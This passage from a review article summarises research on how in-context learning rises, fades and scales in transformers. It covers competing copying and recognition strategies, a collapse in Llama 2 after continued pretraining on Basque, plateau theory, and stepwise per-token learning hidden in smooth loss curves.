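In-context learning declined in networks of every depth tested, and adding layers had no consistent effect on the decline. Wider networks and networks trained on more classes reached a higher peak and declined more slowly. With 256,000 drawings in total, 12,800 classes of 20 drawings preserved in-context learning better than 1,600 classes of 160. An uneven mixture of common and rare classes (α = 1) delayed both the peak and the decline. The same rise and fall occurred when token embeddings from the LLaMA language models replaced the drawings.

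L2 regularisation, a common technique that penalises large weights, seemed to prevent the decline in in-context learning altogether, at least for as long as training continued. It worked when applied to the MLP layers, where earlier research had located much of a model's stored knowledge, or to the part that processes images, but not when applied only to the attention layers. This is fairly good evidence that the growth of in-weights learning was displacing in-context learning. The drawback was that these networks learned little or nothing in their weights.

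### What replaces it

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked inside a smaller network to find out why in-context learning appears at all if something else replaces it. The network had two layers with attention only, and each prompt had just two labelled drawings before the one to classify. They used four tests. In the examples below, the training labels of characters X, Y and Z are 24, 25 and 31:

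| Prompt | What the network has to do |
|---|---|
| X 0, Y 1, X ? | Copy the label beside the matching drawing (0) |
| Y 25, Z 31, X ? | Recall 24 with no help from the prompt |
| Y 24, Z 31, X ? | Recognise that 24, which is in the prompt, belongs to X |
| X 25, Y 24, X ? | Answer 25 if it copies and 24 if it recognises |

Copying came first, and recognition replaced it. The network hardly ever passed the second test, so this recognition was not pure in-weights learning. In the third test, the network used the prompt to narrow down the possible labels and its weights to choose between them, a hybrid that Singh and colleagues call "context-constrained in-weights learning". Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network could both copy and recognize, and the fourth test shows it shifting from copying to recognition.

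The two strategies share the network's second layer, whose heads attend to one of the labels and copy it to the output. The first layer determines which label they pick. At first, its heads attend to the previous token, so the position of each label also carries information about the drawing before it. Later, they attend to their own position, and the choice depends on the label itself. When the researchers froze the first layer at a given point in training, the network's behaviour stopped changing. When they gave earlier checkpoints the second layer from the end of training, the behaviour of checkpoints after the first plateau barely changed.

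This sharing explains why copying appears first. Singh and colleagues trained a network on data with new random labels in every sequence, which left copying as the only available strategy, and the network got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished learning recognition. The second layer of a network trained only on recognition also helped, provided they took it after between about 10 and 32 million sequences. Recognition, the slow strategy, therefore builds a part that copying, the fast one, needs. This help works only for a limited time, because copying never appeared in a network that had already fully learned recognition.

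They reduced this to a small mathematical model:

```
loss = (copying error + μ) × (recognition error) + α × (overlap)
```

Here α is the strength of competition, whereas earlier it measured skew. The network can minimise the first term by perfecting recognition, but perfecting copying still leaves a penalty that depends on μ. Recognition therefore eventually dominates, even though it requires more learning and develops more slowly. The two errors depend on some of the same quantities, which represent the shared second layer. The overlap term penalises the network for keeping both first-layer solutions. In simulations, copying rises and then fades, as it does in the real network.

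If μ is zero, the faster strategy should win permanently. Singh and colleagues looked for a change to the data that would have this effect. Copying is at a disadvantage because the drawing in the prompt always differs slightly from the one to classify, whereas the label that recognition relies on never varies. They therefore used the same drawing in both places, and in-context learning then lasted until the end of training.

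The change also worked in a 12-layer network with longer prompts, but this is weaker evidence because in-context learning hadn't fully faded from the unmodified 12-layer network when training stopped. The result is compatible with Chan and colleagues' finding that more variation among drawings helps. The successful data still had 20 drawings per character across sequences, which makes memorising harder, and removed the variation only within a sequence, which makes copying easier. Text may be closer to this arrangement than handwriting is, since a word repeated in a document usually has the same tokens each time.

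### A collapse in real language models

All these networks kept training on the same kind of data. A change of data can destroy in-context learning much faster, and this has happened in full-sized language models. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, trained several open models for another 10,000 steps on Basque text, with or without 20% English. To test in-context learning without testing knowledge of a language, they wrote prompts such as this one:

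```
85, 24, 63: 85
29, 47, 79: 79
59, 77, 41: 77
19, 81, 88:
```

The right answer is 88, the largest number. There are seven such tasks, with 150 items each. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | Before | After Basque and English | After Basque only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 44.7 | 43.4 | 20.1 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 49.2 | 47.8 | 29.4 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 51.9 | 50.2 | 43.6 |
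| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 41.3 | 42.0 | 41.2 |

Without English, the smaller Llama 2's score dropped to nearly zero in the first few steps and then partly recovered, so its final score understates how far it fell. With English, its score declined slightly over the first 2,000 steps and then stayed almost constant.

Elhady and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on new Basque text. This is the usual measure of progress, but it didn't reveal the damage. It fell in much the same way in both runs, ending at 3.58 without English and 3.35 with it, a difference of only 0.07 nats in loss. The researchers also gave the model Basque exam questions with worked examples and measured its perplexity on the answer labels. This rose sharply in the first few training steps, an early sign of the damage. Accuracy on the same exams didn't clearly separate the two runs until about step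 3,000.

Five of the seven tasks have three items to choose from and two have four, so picking an item from the list at random would score about 31%. The smaller Llama 2 started only 14 points above this level and ended far below it, at almost zero, so the collapse mostly shows that it stopped answering in the form set by the examples. That is still a loss of in-context learning, but it is closer to losing the ability to recognise the task than to losing the ability to find the largest number.

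The cause seems to be the abrupt switch of language. Without English, the parameters moved further from their starting values in the first ten steps than in the entire run with English. Including English in only the first 1,000 steps kept the score at 42.9%. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 already predicted Basque well, so the switch was smaller for them, and they lost less. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth raised the final score only to 29.4%, and the model learned less Basque.

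These results also limit where we can apply Du and colleagues' finding that models with the same loss get about the same test scores. They found this in models trained from scratch on one mixture of text. After training switches to another language, two models with nearly the same loss on Basque can differ greatly in how they use a prompt.

### Why a decline is a problem for both accounts

Neither account predicts any of this. Wei and colleagues' definition does not allow for a model that had an ability and lost it. On the gradual account, more training should never make in-context learning worse for long.

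Comparing only finished models can also make in-context learning seem to emerge suddenly with size. In the 2023 fading experiments, the ability lasted longer in wider networks. A narrow network may therefore have gained and lost it by the end of training, while a wide one trained for the same number of steps still has it.

Forecasting is also harder, because the rising part of a curve gives no obvious sign of where it will start to fall. Supporters of the gradual account could correctly reply that the fading in Singh and colleagues' networks was slow and measurable. That would preserve the claim that in-context learning changes gradually, but not the claim that it accumulates. Llama 2's collapse, however, was fast and did not show up in the measure that developers normally watch.

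### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer one explanation for both the rise and the decline. They studied three problems: predicting the colours of balls drawn from urns, the regression problem that Raventós and colleagues used, and a classification task. In each, the transformer's predictions moved between those of a memorising method, which knows the training tasks, and those of a general method, which knows only how such tasks arise. They model its predictions as a weighted average of the two:

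```
prediction = p × memorising prediction + (1 − p) × general prediction
```

The value of p depends on a trade-off between fit and complexity. The memorising method fits the training data better but is more complex, because it has to store every task. Early in training, there is too little data for the better fit to outweigh the added complexity, so the general method dominates. As data accumulates, the better fit counts for more, and p rises.

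A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this can produce a switch. Suppose the extra complexity of memorising adds a penalty of 1,000 nats, and memorising saves 0.01 nats per training sequence. The total saving equals the penalty after 100,000 sequences. With twice as many tasks, the penalty might double to 2,000 nats. The saving per sequence would also shrink, say to 0.006 nats, because a larger set of tasks looks more like the general case. The total saving would then equal the penalty after about 333,000 sequences, more than three times as many.

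Wurgaft and colleagues predicted and found that the time before in-context learning fades grows faster than the number of tasks. Their full model has three adjustable values and closely matches the transformers' predictions throughout training, including in conditions they didn't use to set those values. The model can forecast when a network will change strategy, but to make that forecast they had to know both strategies in advance and calculate what each would predict, which nobody can do for ordinary text.

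### Two thresholds with different causes

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, returned to Markov chains but drew the training sequences from a fixed set of chains, so that memorising was possible. With ten symbols and a two-layer transformer, the outcome depended on the number of chains:

- With fewer than about 94, the transformer memorised them and never learned to handle new ones.
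- With more than about 94, it learned to handle new chains, and then gradually went over to memorising if training continued for long enough.
- With more than about 7,000, it should never go over to memorising.

Both sudden and gradual changes occur during training in this one system. All the transformers began by counting symbols. Some then suddenly learned to handle new chains, as in Edelman and colleagues' experiments. Others memorised more gradually, first identifying a chain from the frequencies of its symbols and later from its pairs of symbols.

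The transition is also abrupt as the number of chains varies, and it occurs at 94. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 transformers on 94 chains with different random seeds. Some formed induction heads early, and others still had not by the end of training.

They explain the lower threshold as a race between the induction circuit and memorisation. The induction circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer with more chains. Whichever circuit works first gets most of the later training signal, leaving little for the other. To test this, they slowed the learning of the induction circuit without changing the network, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of the chain behind each sequence, the threshold rose tenfold. These interventions make the explanation much more convincing than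 the timing alone would.

The upper threshold seems to exist because a network can store only so many chains. Its value is less certain. No run can show that a transformer will never memorise, so the researchers extrapolated from how quickly the waiting time grows. A second method gave about 5,000 instead of 7,000.

Under the broad definition, the memorising circuit also performs in-context learning. It averages information over the whole prompt into a compact code for the chain, and later parts of the network use that code to look up the right probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues inserted the code from one chain's sequence while the transformer was processing another's, its predictions followed the first chain. The code resembles the task codes that function-vector heads carry in language models, and the circuit provides a mechanism for what Pan and colleagues call task recognition.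 In these networks, the ability to learn a new task from the prompt fades, while the ability to recognise an old one improves.

### How far the results carry over to language models

The networks in most of these experiments are tiny. Several have two layers, and the standard 12-layer network in the 2023 fading experiments represents each token with 64 numbers, compared with thousands in a modern language model. All the experiments except Elhady and colleagues' used artificial data.

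The more important difference is that either strategy could solve every training sequence in the experiments on fading, which allowed one to replace the other. This is seldom true of ordinary text. A model can't learn the name of a new story's main character by memorising its training data, so reading the earlier text remains useful however long training lasts. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the many rare words in language could also explain why nobody had documented such fading in large language models. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the in-context learning score stayed near its peak for the rest of training, and Yin and Steinhardt saw few-shot accuracy rise until the end of training.

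This makes general fading unlikely in ordinary pretraining, but it doesn't rule out losses on particular tasks. Repeating the same data many times brings training closer to the conditions of the experiments, since repetition makes memorising more useful. Developers can't use the thresholds to decide how much repetition is safe. As Raventós and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks or measure their diversity, so developers have no number to compare with their threshold of 2¹⁴ or Gibson and colleagues' 94.

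## Theory and decomposition: how sudden steps can add up to smooth curves

Training changes a model's parameters only slightly at each step, so it isn't obvious why a model would learn anything suddenly. One explanation is that two parts of a network each depend on the other to learn much, so progress is slow until both have learned a little.

### A feedback loop between attention and the weights that use it

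In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) used a very simple task to study this. The input is a sequence of T tokens, each a list of d random numbers, and the right answer depends only on the last token. The model has to learn to attend to that token and learn output weights that turn its numbers into the answer. At the start, it attends to all tokens equally and its output weights are zero.

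While the output weights are zero, attending to one token rather than another doesn't change the loss, so attention gets no training signal. The output weights can start learning immediately, but only slowly, because the right token makes up a small part of their input (1/512 in a sequence of 512). As they improve, attending to the right token begins to lower the loss. Attention then shifts towards that token, which gives the output weights a clearer signal, and both learn faster and faster.

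Let w be the progress of the output weights, and Δa the last token's lead over the others in attention score. While the right token still gets little attention, the equations in the paper reduce approximately to:

```
speed of w   = e^Δa / (√d × T)
speed of Δa  = w × e^Δa / (√d × T)
```

For a sequence of 512 tokens, their solution is:

| Share of the plateau elapsed | Progress of output weights (w) | Attention to the right token |
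|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.20% |
| 38% | 0.5 | 0.22% |
| 68% | 1 | 0.32% |
| 95% | 2 | 1.4% |
| 99.7% | 3 | 15% |

Attention barely changes for two thirds of the plateau, then rises about tenfold in the last twentieth. Its growth keeps accelerating, and the equations contain no threshold. The output weights progress more steadily, so a researcher could use w to anticipate the rise well in advance, but measuring w requires already knowing the right output weights.

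Zucchet and colleagues estimate how long the model takes to reduce its loss by a share ε:

```
plateau ≈ (√d × T / 2) × ln(ε × √d × T)
```

The plateau therefore roughly doubles in length when the sequence is twice as long, and grows by a little over 40% when each token has twice as many numbers. The logarithm in the formula is doubtful, though. With d = 64 and ε = 0.8, the formula makes the plateau 2.17 times as long when T goes from 512 to 1,024, but in the simulations the plateau grew as T^0.99 × d^0.49, which gives a factor of 1.99. The formula comes from an approximation that holds only near the start of training and leaves out the acceleration at the end. The two equations above include that acceleration and give a plateau of about 1.25 × √d × T, with no logarithm, which fits the simulations better.

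### Why repetition shortens the wait

If the relevant token appears B times in a sequence, it gets B times as much attention from the start, and the plateau becomes B times shorter. Repetition across sequences also helps. If one token fills the relevant position with probability p, the plateau shrinks by a factor of √(p²d + (1 − p)²), which is about four when p is 0.5 and d is 64. The model first learns the answer for this common token, which draws attention to the right position, where the model can then learn about the other tokens. The benefit is temporary, because such uneven data slow learning in the long run.

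A standard two-layer transformer also had a plateau and a sudden drop on a more realistic version of the task, but the length of its plateau grew as T^0.80 × d^1.29. The exponents also depended on the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying what delays a jump than for predicting how long the delay will be.

Zucchet and colleagues then studied in-context learning itself. Their transformers read a list of token pairs, saw the first token of one pair again, and had to predict the second. An induction head solves this task. Doubling the number of pairs made the model take almost five times as long to reach 5% accuracy, while doubling the vocabulary made it take 1.7 times as long. The researchers suspect that the number of pairs matters so much because two attention layers have to learn together. Both layers changed at the same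 time, in a single jump.

Repetition within a sequence made this jump happen up to four times sooner, and repetition across sequences up to twice as soon. With too much repetition, the models learned a shortcut, such as choosing the most frequent partner in the list, which failed on lists without repeats.

Aoyama and colleagues found that their language models needed fewer updates to form induction heads when the context was longer. This seems to conflict with the theory, but the theory assumes that the number of repeats stays fixed as the sequence gets longer, whereas a longer passage of real text usually contains more repeats. The longer passage also gives the model more predictions to learn from in each update.

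### Competing solutions

A jump can also happen when a network has two stable solutions and switches from one to the other. Lavie and colleagues analyse this for the previous-token copying that an induction head relies on. They vary the number of training sequences, P, and calculate which attention pattern is most probable for each P, given the data and a built-in preference for small weights. The competing patterns are pooling, which spreads attention equally over all tokens, and copying, which puts all attention on the previous token.

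With softmax attention, the standard kind, each position's attention adds up to 100%. Pooling and copying are then two separate solutions, with worse patterns between them. More data improves the copying solution, which becomes the better of the two at about 300 sequences. At that point the best pattern jumps from pooling to copying without passing through anything in between, which physicists call a first-order transition.

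Linear attention weights don't have to sum to a fixed total, so a network can also leave attention unused, and it does so when it has very little data. As the amount of data increases, pooling begins at a definite point and grows continuously from zero, which is a second-order transition. This point is at about 23 sequences in the theory but about 100 in the description of the experiments. From roughly 320 sequences onwards, copying gradually replaces pooling without another transition.

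Networks trained in the usual way followed these predictions closely. With softmax attention, every run reached the predicted best solution. With linear attention, some runs got stuck at other solutions, and Lavie and colleagues excluded them. They studied a single layer that took random tokens as input and was given the right answer at every position. They have not yet tested whether the transition stays sharp when a second layer uses the copied information, as in a real induction head.

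Their conclusion that softmax attention gives no warning still allows for signs within a single training run, such as the progress of the output weights in the table above. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that before suddenly improving, small transformers learning algorithmic tasks repeated the same outputs, and their internal states for different positions became nearly alike.

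If a network is stuck in the worse valley, random variation between training batches may eventually push it out. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses this to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it suddenly does well on new data. The logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to batch size divided by learning rate, so larger batches, which contain less noise, should make the wait much longer. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads formed after fewer updates when batches were larger. Escape by noise is therefore unlikely to explain the early jump in copying, even if it explains grokking.

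### The arithmetic of many small jumps

Suppose that a model's loss on each token of a test text is 5 nats until some learning time, and 1 nat from then on. No token ever improves gradually. Let the learning times start at 1 and have a density proportional to t^−(1+a), so that many tokens come early and a long tail comes late. The share of tokens still unlearned at time T is:

```
∫ from T to ∞ of a × t^−(1+a) dt = T^−a
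```

With a = 0.5, this gives:

| Time T | Share still unlearned | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5.00 |
| 4 | 50% | 3.00 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.40 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1.04 |

The average follows 1 + 4 × T^−0.5, a power law with a floor, which is the shape researchers usually fit to language model loss. If the text had only ten tokens, the average would fall in visible steps of 0.4 nats. With a million tokens, each step is 0.000004 nats and the curve looks smooth.

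This works only if the learning times are well spread out. If a tenth of the tokens shared the same learning time, the average would drop by 0.4 nats at once. Induction heads come closer to this case, which is why their formation leaves a bump in the loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, warns that the absence of a bump is not evidence against sudden changes. The review builds on the quantisation model that Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023. In their account, a model learns separate units of ability, each possibly all at once, and some units are needed more often than others in the training text.

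### Learning times of single tokens

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for these steps in real language models. They made more than 110 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters and between 1 and 300 billion training tokens. In the run they analysed most closely, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, they recorded the loss on each token of a fixed test text at many checkpoints. To each token's record they fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with a plateau on either side:

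```
loss at t = final loss + drop × [1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−λ × (t − τ)))]
```

Here τ is the learning time, the midpoint of the fall, and λ is the sharpness of the fall. The average of all the fitted curves closely matched the measured loss. The learning times had a long tail that roughly followed a power law, as in the calculation above.

Wang and colleagues then gave every token the same average pulse of improvement, placed at the time that token was learned. The sum of these pulses reproduced how fast the total loss fell throughout training. The total therefore depended much more on when each token was learned than on exactly how its loss fell.

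The same procedure worked with the amount of training data on the horizontal axis (50 runs) and with model size, measured as computation per token (60 runs). On the model-size axis, a step means that smaller models predict a token badly and larger ones predict it well, which is the sudden-jump account at the scale of a single token. But every model on that axis trained on 10 billion tokens, so some of the smaller ones might have learned the token with more training.

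The reconstruction is a limited test because it takes the learning times and the average pulse from the same records it uses them to explain. Wang and colleagues ran a more convincing experiment with artificial data. They trained a transformer on arithmetic problems of ten difficulty levels, all equally common. The model learned the levels in order, and its average loss fell in nearly a straight line instead of following a power law. This is what evenly spread learning times should produce.

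They also used the learning times to adjust the training data for another model. Between steps 2,000 and 3,800, they increased the share of passages whose tokens a reference model had learned during those same steps. The new model's loss on the test text fell 11% faster.

A good sigmoid fit doesn't prove that learning was sudden, since a sigmoid with a small λ describes a slow decline just as well. Fitting one sigmoid per token also assumes that the loss falls in one step, but many tokens probably need several skills. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) address this by splitting each token's change in loss according to the directions in which the parameters moved. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated them only by digit position, while grouping them by the split curves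 also picked out the tokens that required carrying. The loss on even a single token can therefore hide sudden improvements.

A smooth total can also come from smooth parts. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, derived the loss of a simplified transformer with linear attention that learns to fit a straight-line relation from examples in its prompt. When the inputs vary in the same way in every prompt and the model has many layers, its loss after training time t is:

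```
loss = sum over k of  ω_k λ_k / (1 + 4 ω_k λ_k³ t)
```

Each k is one direction in which the inputs vary. λ_k measures how much they vary in that direction, and ω_k measures how strongly the tasks depend on it. With ω_k = 1, the error in a direction with λ_k = 1 halves by t = 0.25, while the error in one with λ_k = 0.1 takes until t = 250 to halve. The sum of such terms can follow a power law, but each term falls fastest at the start, with no plateau or jump. In this calculation, Bordelon and colleagues adjust one combined matrix directly, so the model has no separate parts whose learning depends on each other. This probably explains why there is no plateau.

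### Sudden jumps in single runs and gradual change in the average

Zhao and colleagues studied averages over training runs instead of tokens. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, depending on whether the model had learned a method that worked on longer numbers. As models grew, the share of runs scoring above 20% rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. The most common score jumped at the size where success became more common than failure.

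An invented example shows what this does to an ordinary comparison of model sizes. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed ones 5%, and that the chance of success rises steadily over four sizes:

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score over many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14% |
| 2 | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 65% | 60% |
| 4 | 90% | 82% |

The average climbs evenly, but a researcher who trains one model per size has a 71% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 90%. The jump falls between the second and third sizes in about half of these cases and elsewhere in the rest. Two teams using the same recipe could therefore report different thresholds without either making a mistake.

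Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they used a continuous metric, the highest loss on any one token of each answer, so the clusters were not a result of all-or-nothing scoring. No run succeeded at the smallest sizes, and the successful cluster appeared abruptly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Learning the method thus requires a minimum size, as the sudden-jump account would suggest, but that minimum can be well below the size at which a typical run succeeds.

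Repeating full pretraining hundreds of times would take too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5 models. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 seeds. With 10% MMLU questions, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored either near 0% or at least 25%. Chance is 25%, so the runs near 0% had not learned to answer with one of the options, and the gap between the two groups mostly reflects whether a run learned the answer format. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better.

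The loss on MMLU answers also clustered, while the loss on ordinary training text formed a single smooth group. Two runs can therefore have similar training loss but differ in whether they have an ability. Because all the runs shared pretrained lower layers, the experiment doesn't show how much complete pretraining runs would differ.

Other evidence on seeds is mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between models with 1.3 billion parameters trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens, even when they saw the data in the same order. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) summarises repeated Pythia runs as broadly stable, with some outliers. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on many tests of grammar, scored from 0 to 1, and found a median gap of 0.020 between the best and worst seed. But three seeds can easily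 miss a second cluster. If one run in ten fails, three runs will all succeed 73% of the time.

### What follows for in-context learning

Both accounts can be right at different levels. Pythia's gradual progress at translation, for example, may consist of a sudden step for each noun, and researchers would have to plot the nouns separately to find out. Likewise, a gradual average over seeds is little help to a developer who trains only one large model, except for estimating the chance that the model will have the ability.

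Neither the token study nor the seed study shows that few-shot learning behaves like this. Wang and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text, so a token's learning time shows when the model began to predict it well, not whether worked examples in a prompt would help. Zhao and colleagues included worked examples in their training sequences for addition, but they didn't compare accuracy with and without them, so we don't know how much the examples helped.

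In the token study, Wang and colleagues measured how much preceding text the model needed to predict each token almost as well as it did with the full context. On average, the model learned tokens later when they needed more text, and this trend continued beyond 256 tokens of context. Models therefore seem to keep improving at in-context learning in the broad sense, learning to use distant context long after the early jump in copying.

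This later learning doesn't show up in the in-context learning score, which stays nearly flat after the jump. Tokens that need so much context may be too rare to affect the score, or improvement at the 50th token may offset the gains on them.

Existing theories are consistent with either sudden or gradual development of few-shot learning. In-context learning appears in a jump in the pair-recall task, where two attention layers must learn together, but improves smoothly from the first step in the regression model of Bordelon and colleagues. Researchers could test few-shot learning directly by recording the in-context gain on each item of a task at closely spaced checkpoints, in many runs that differ only in their seed. If the gain on individual items rose slowly in every run, hidden jumps could not explain the smooth average.
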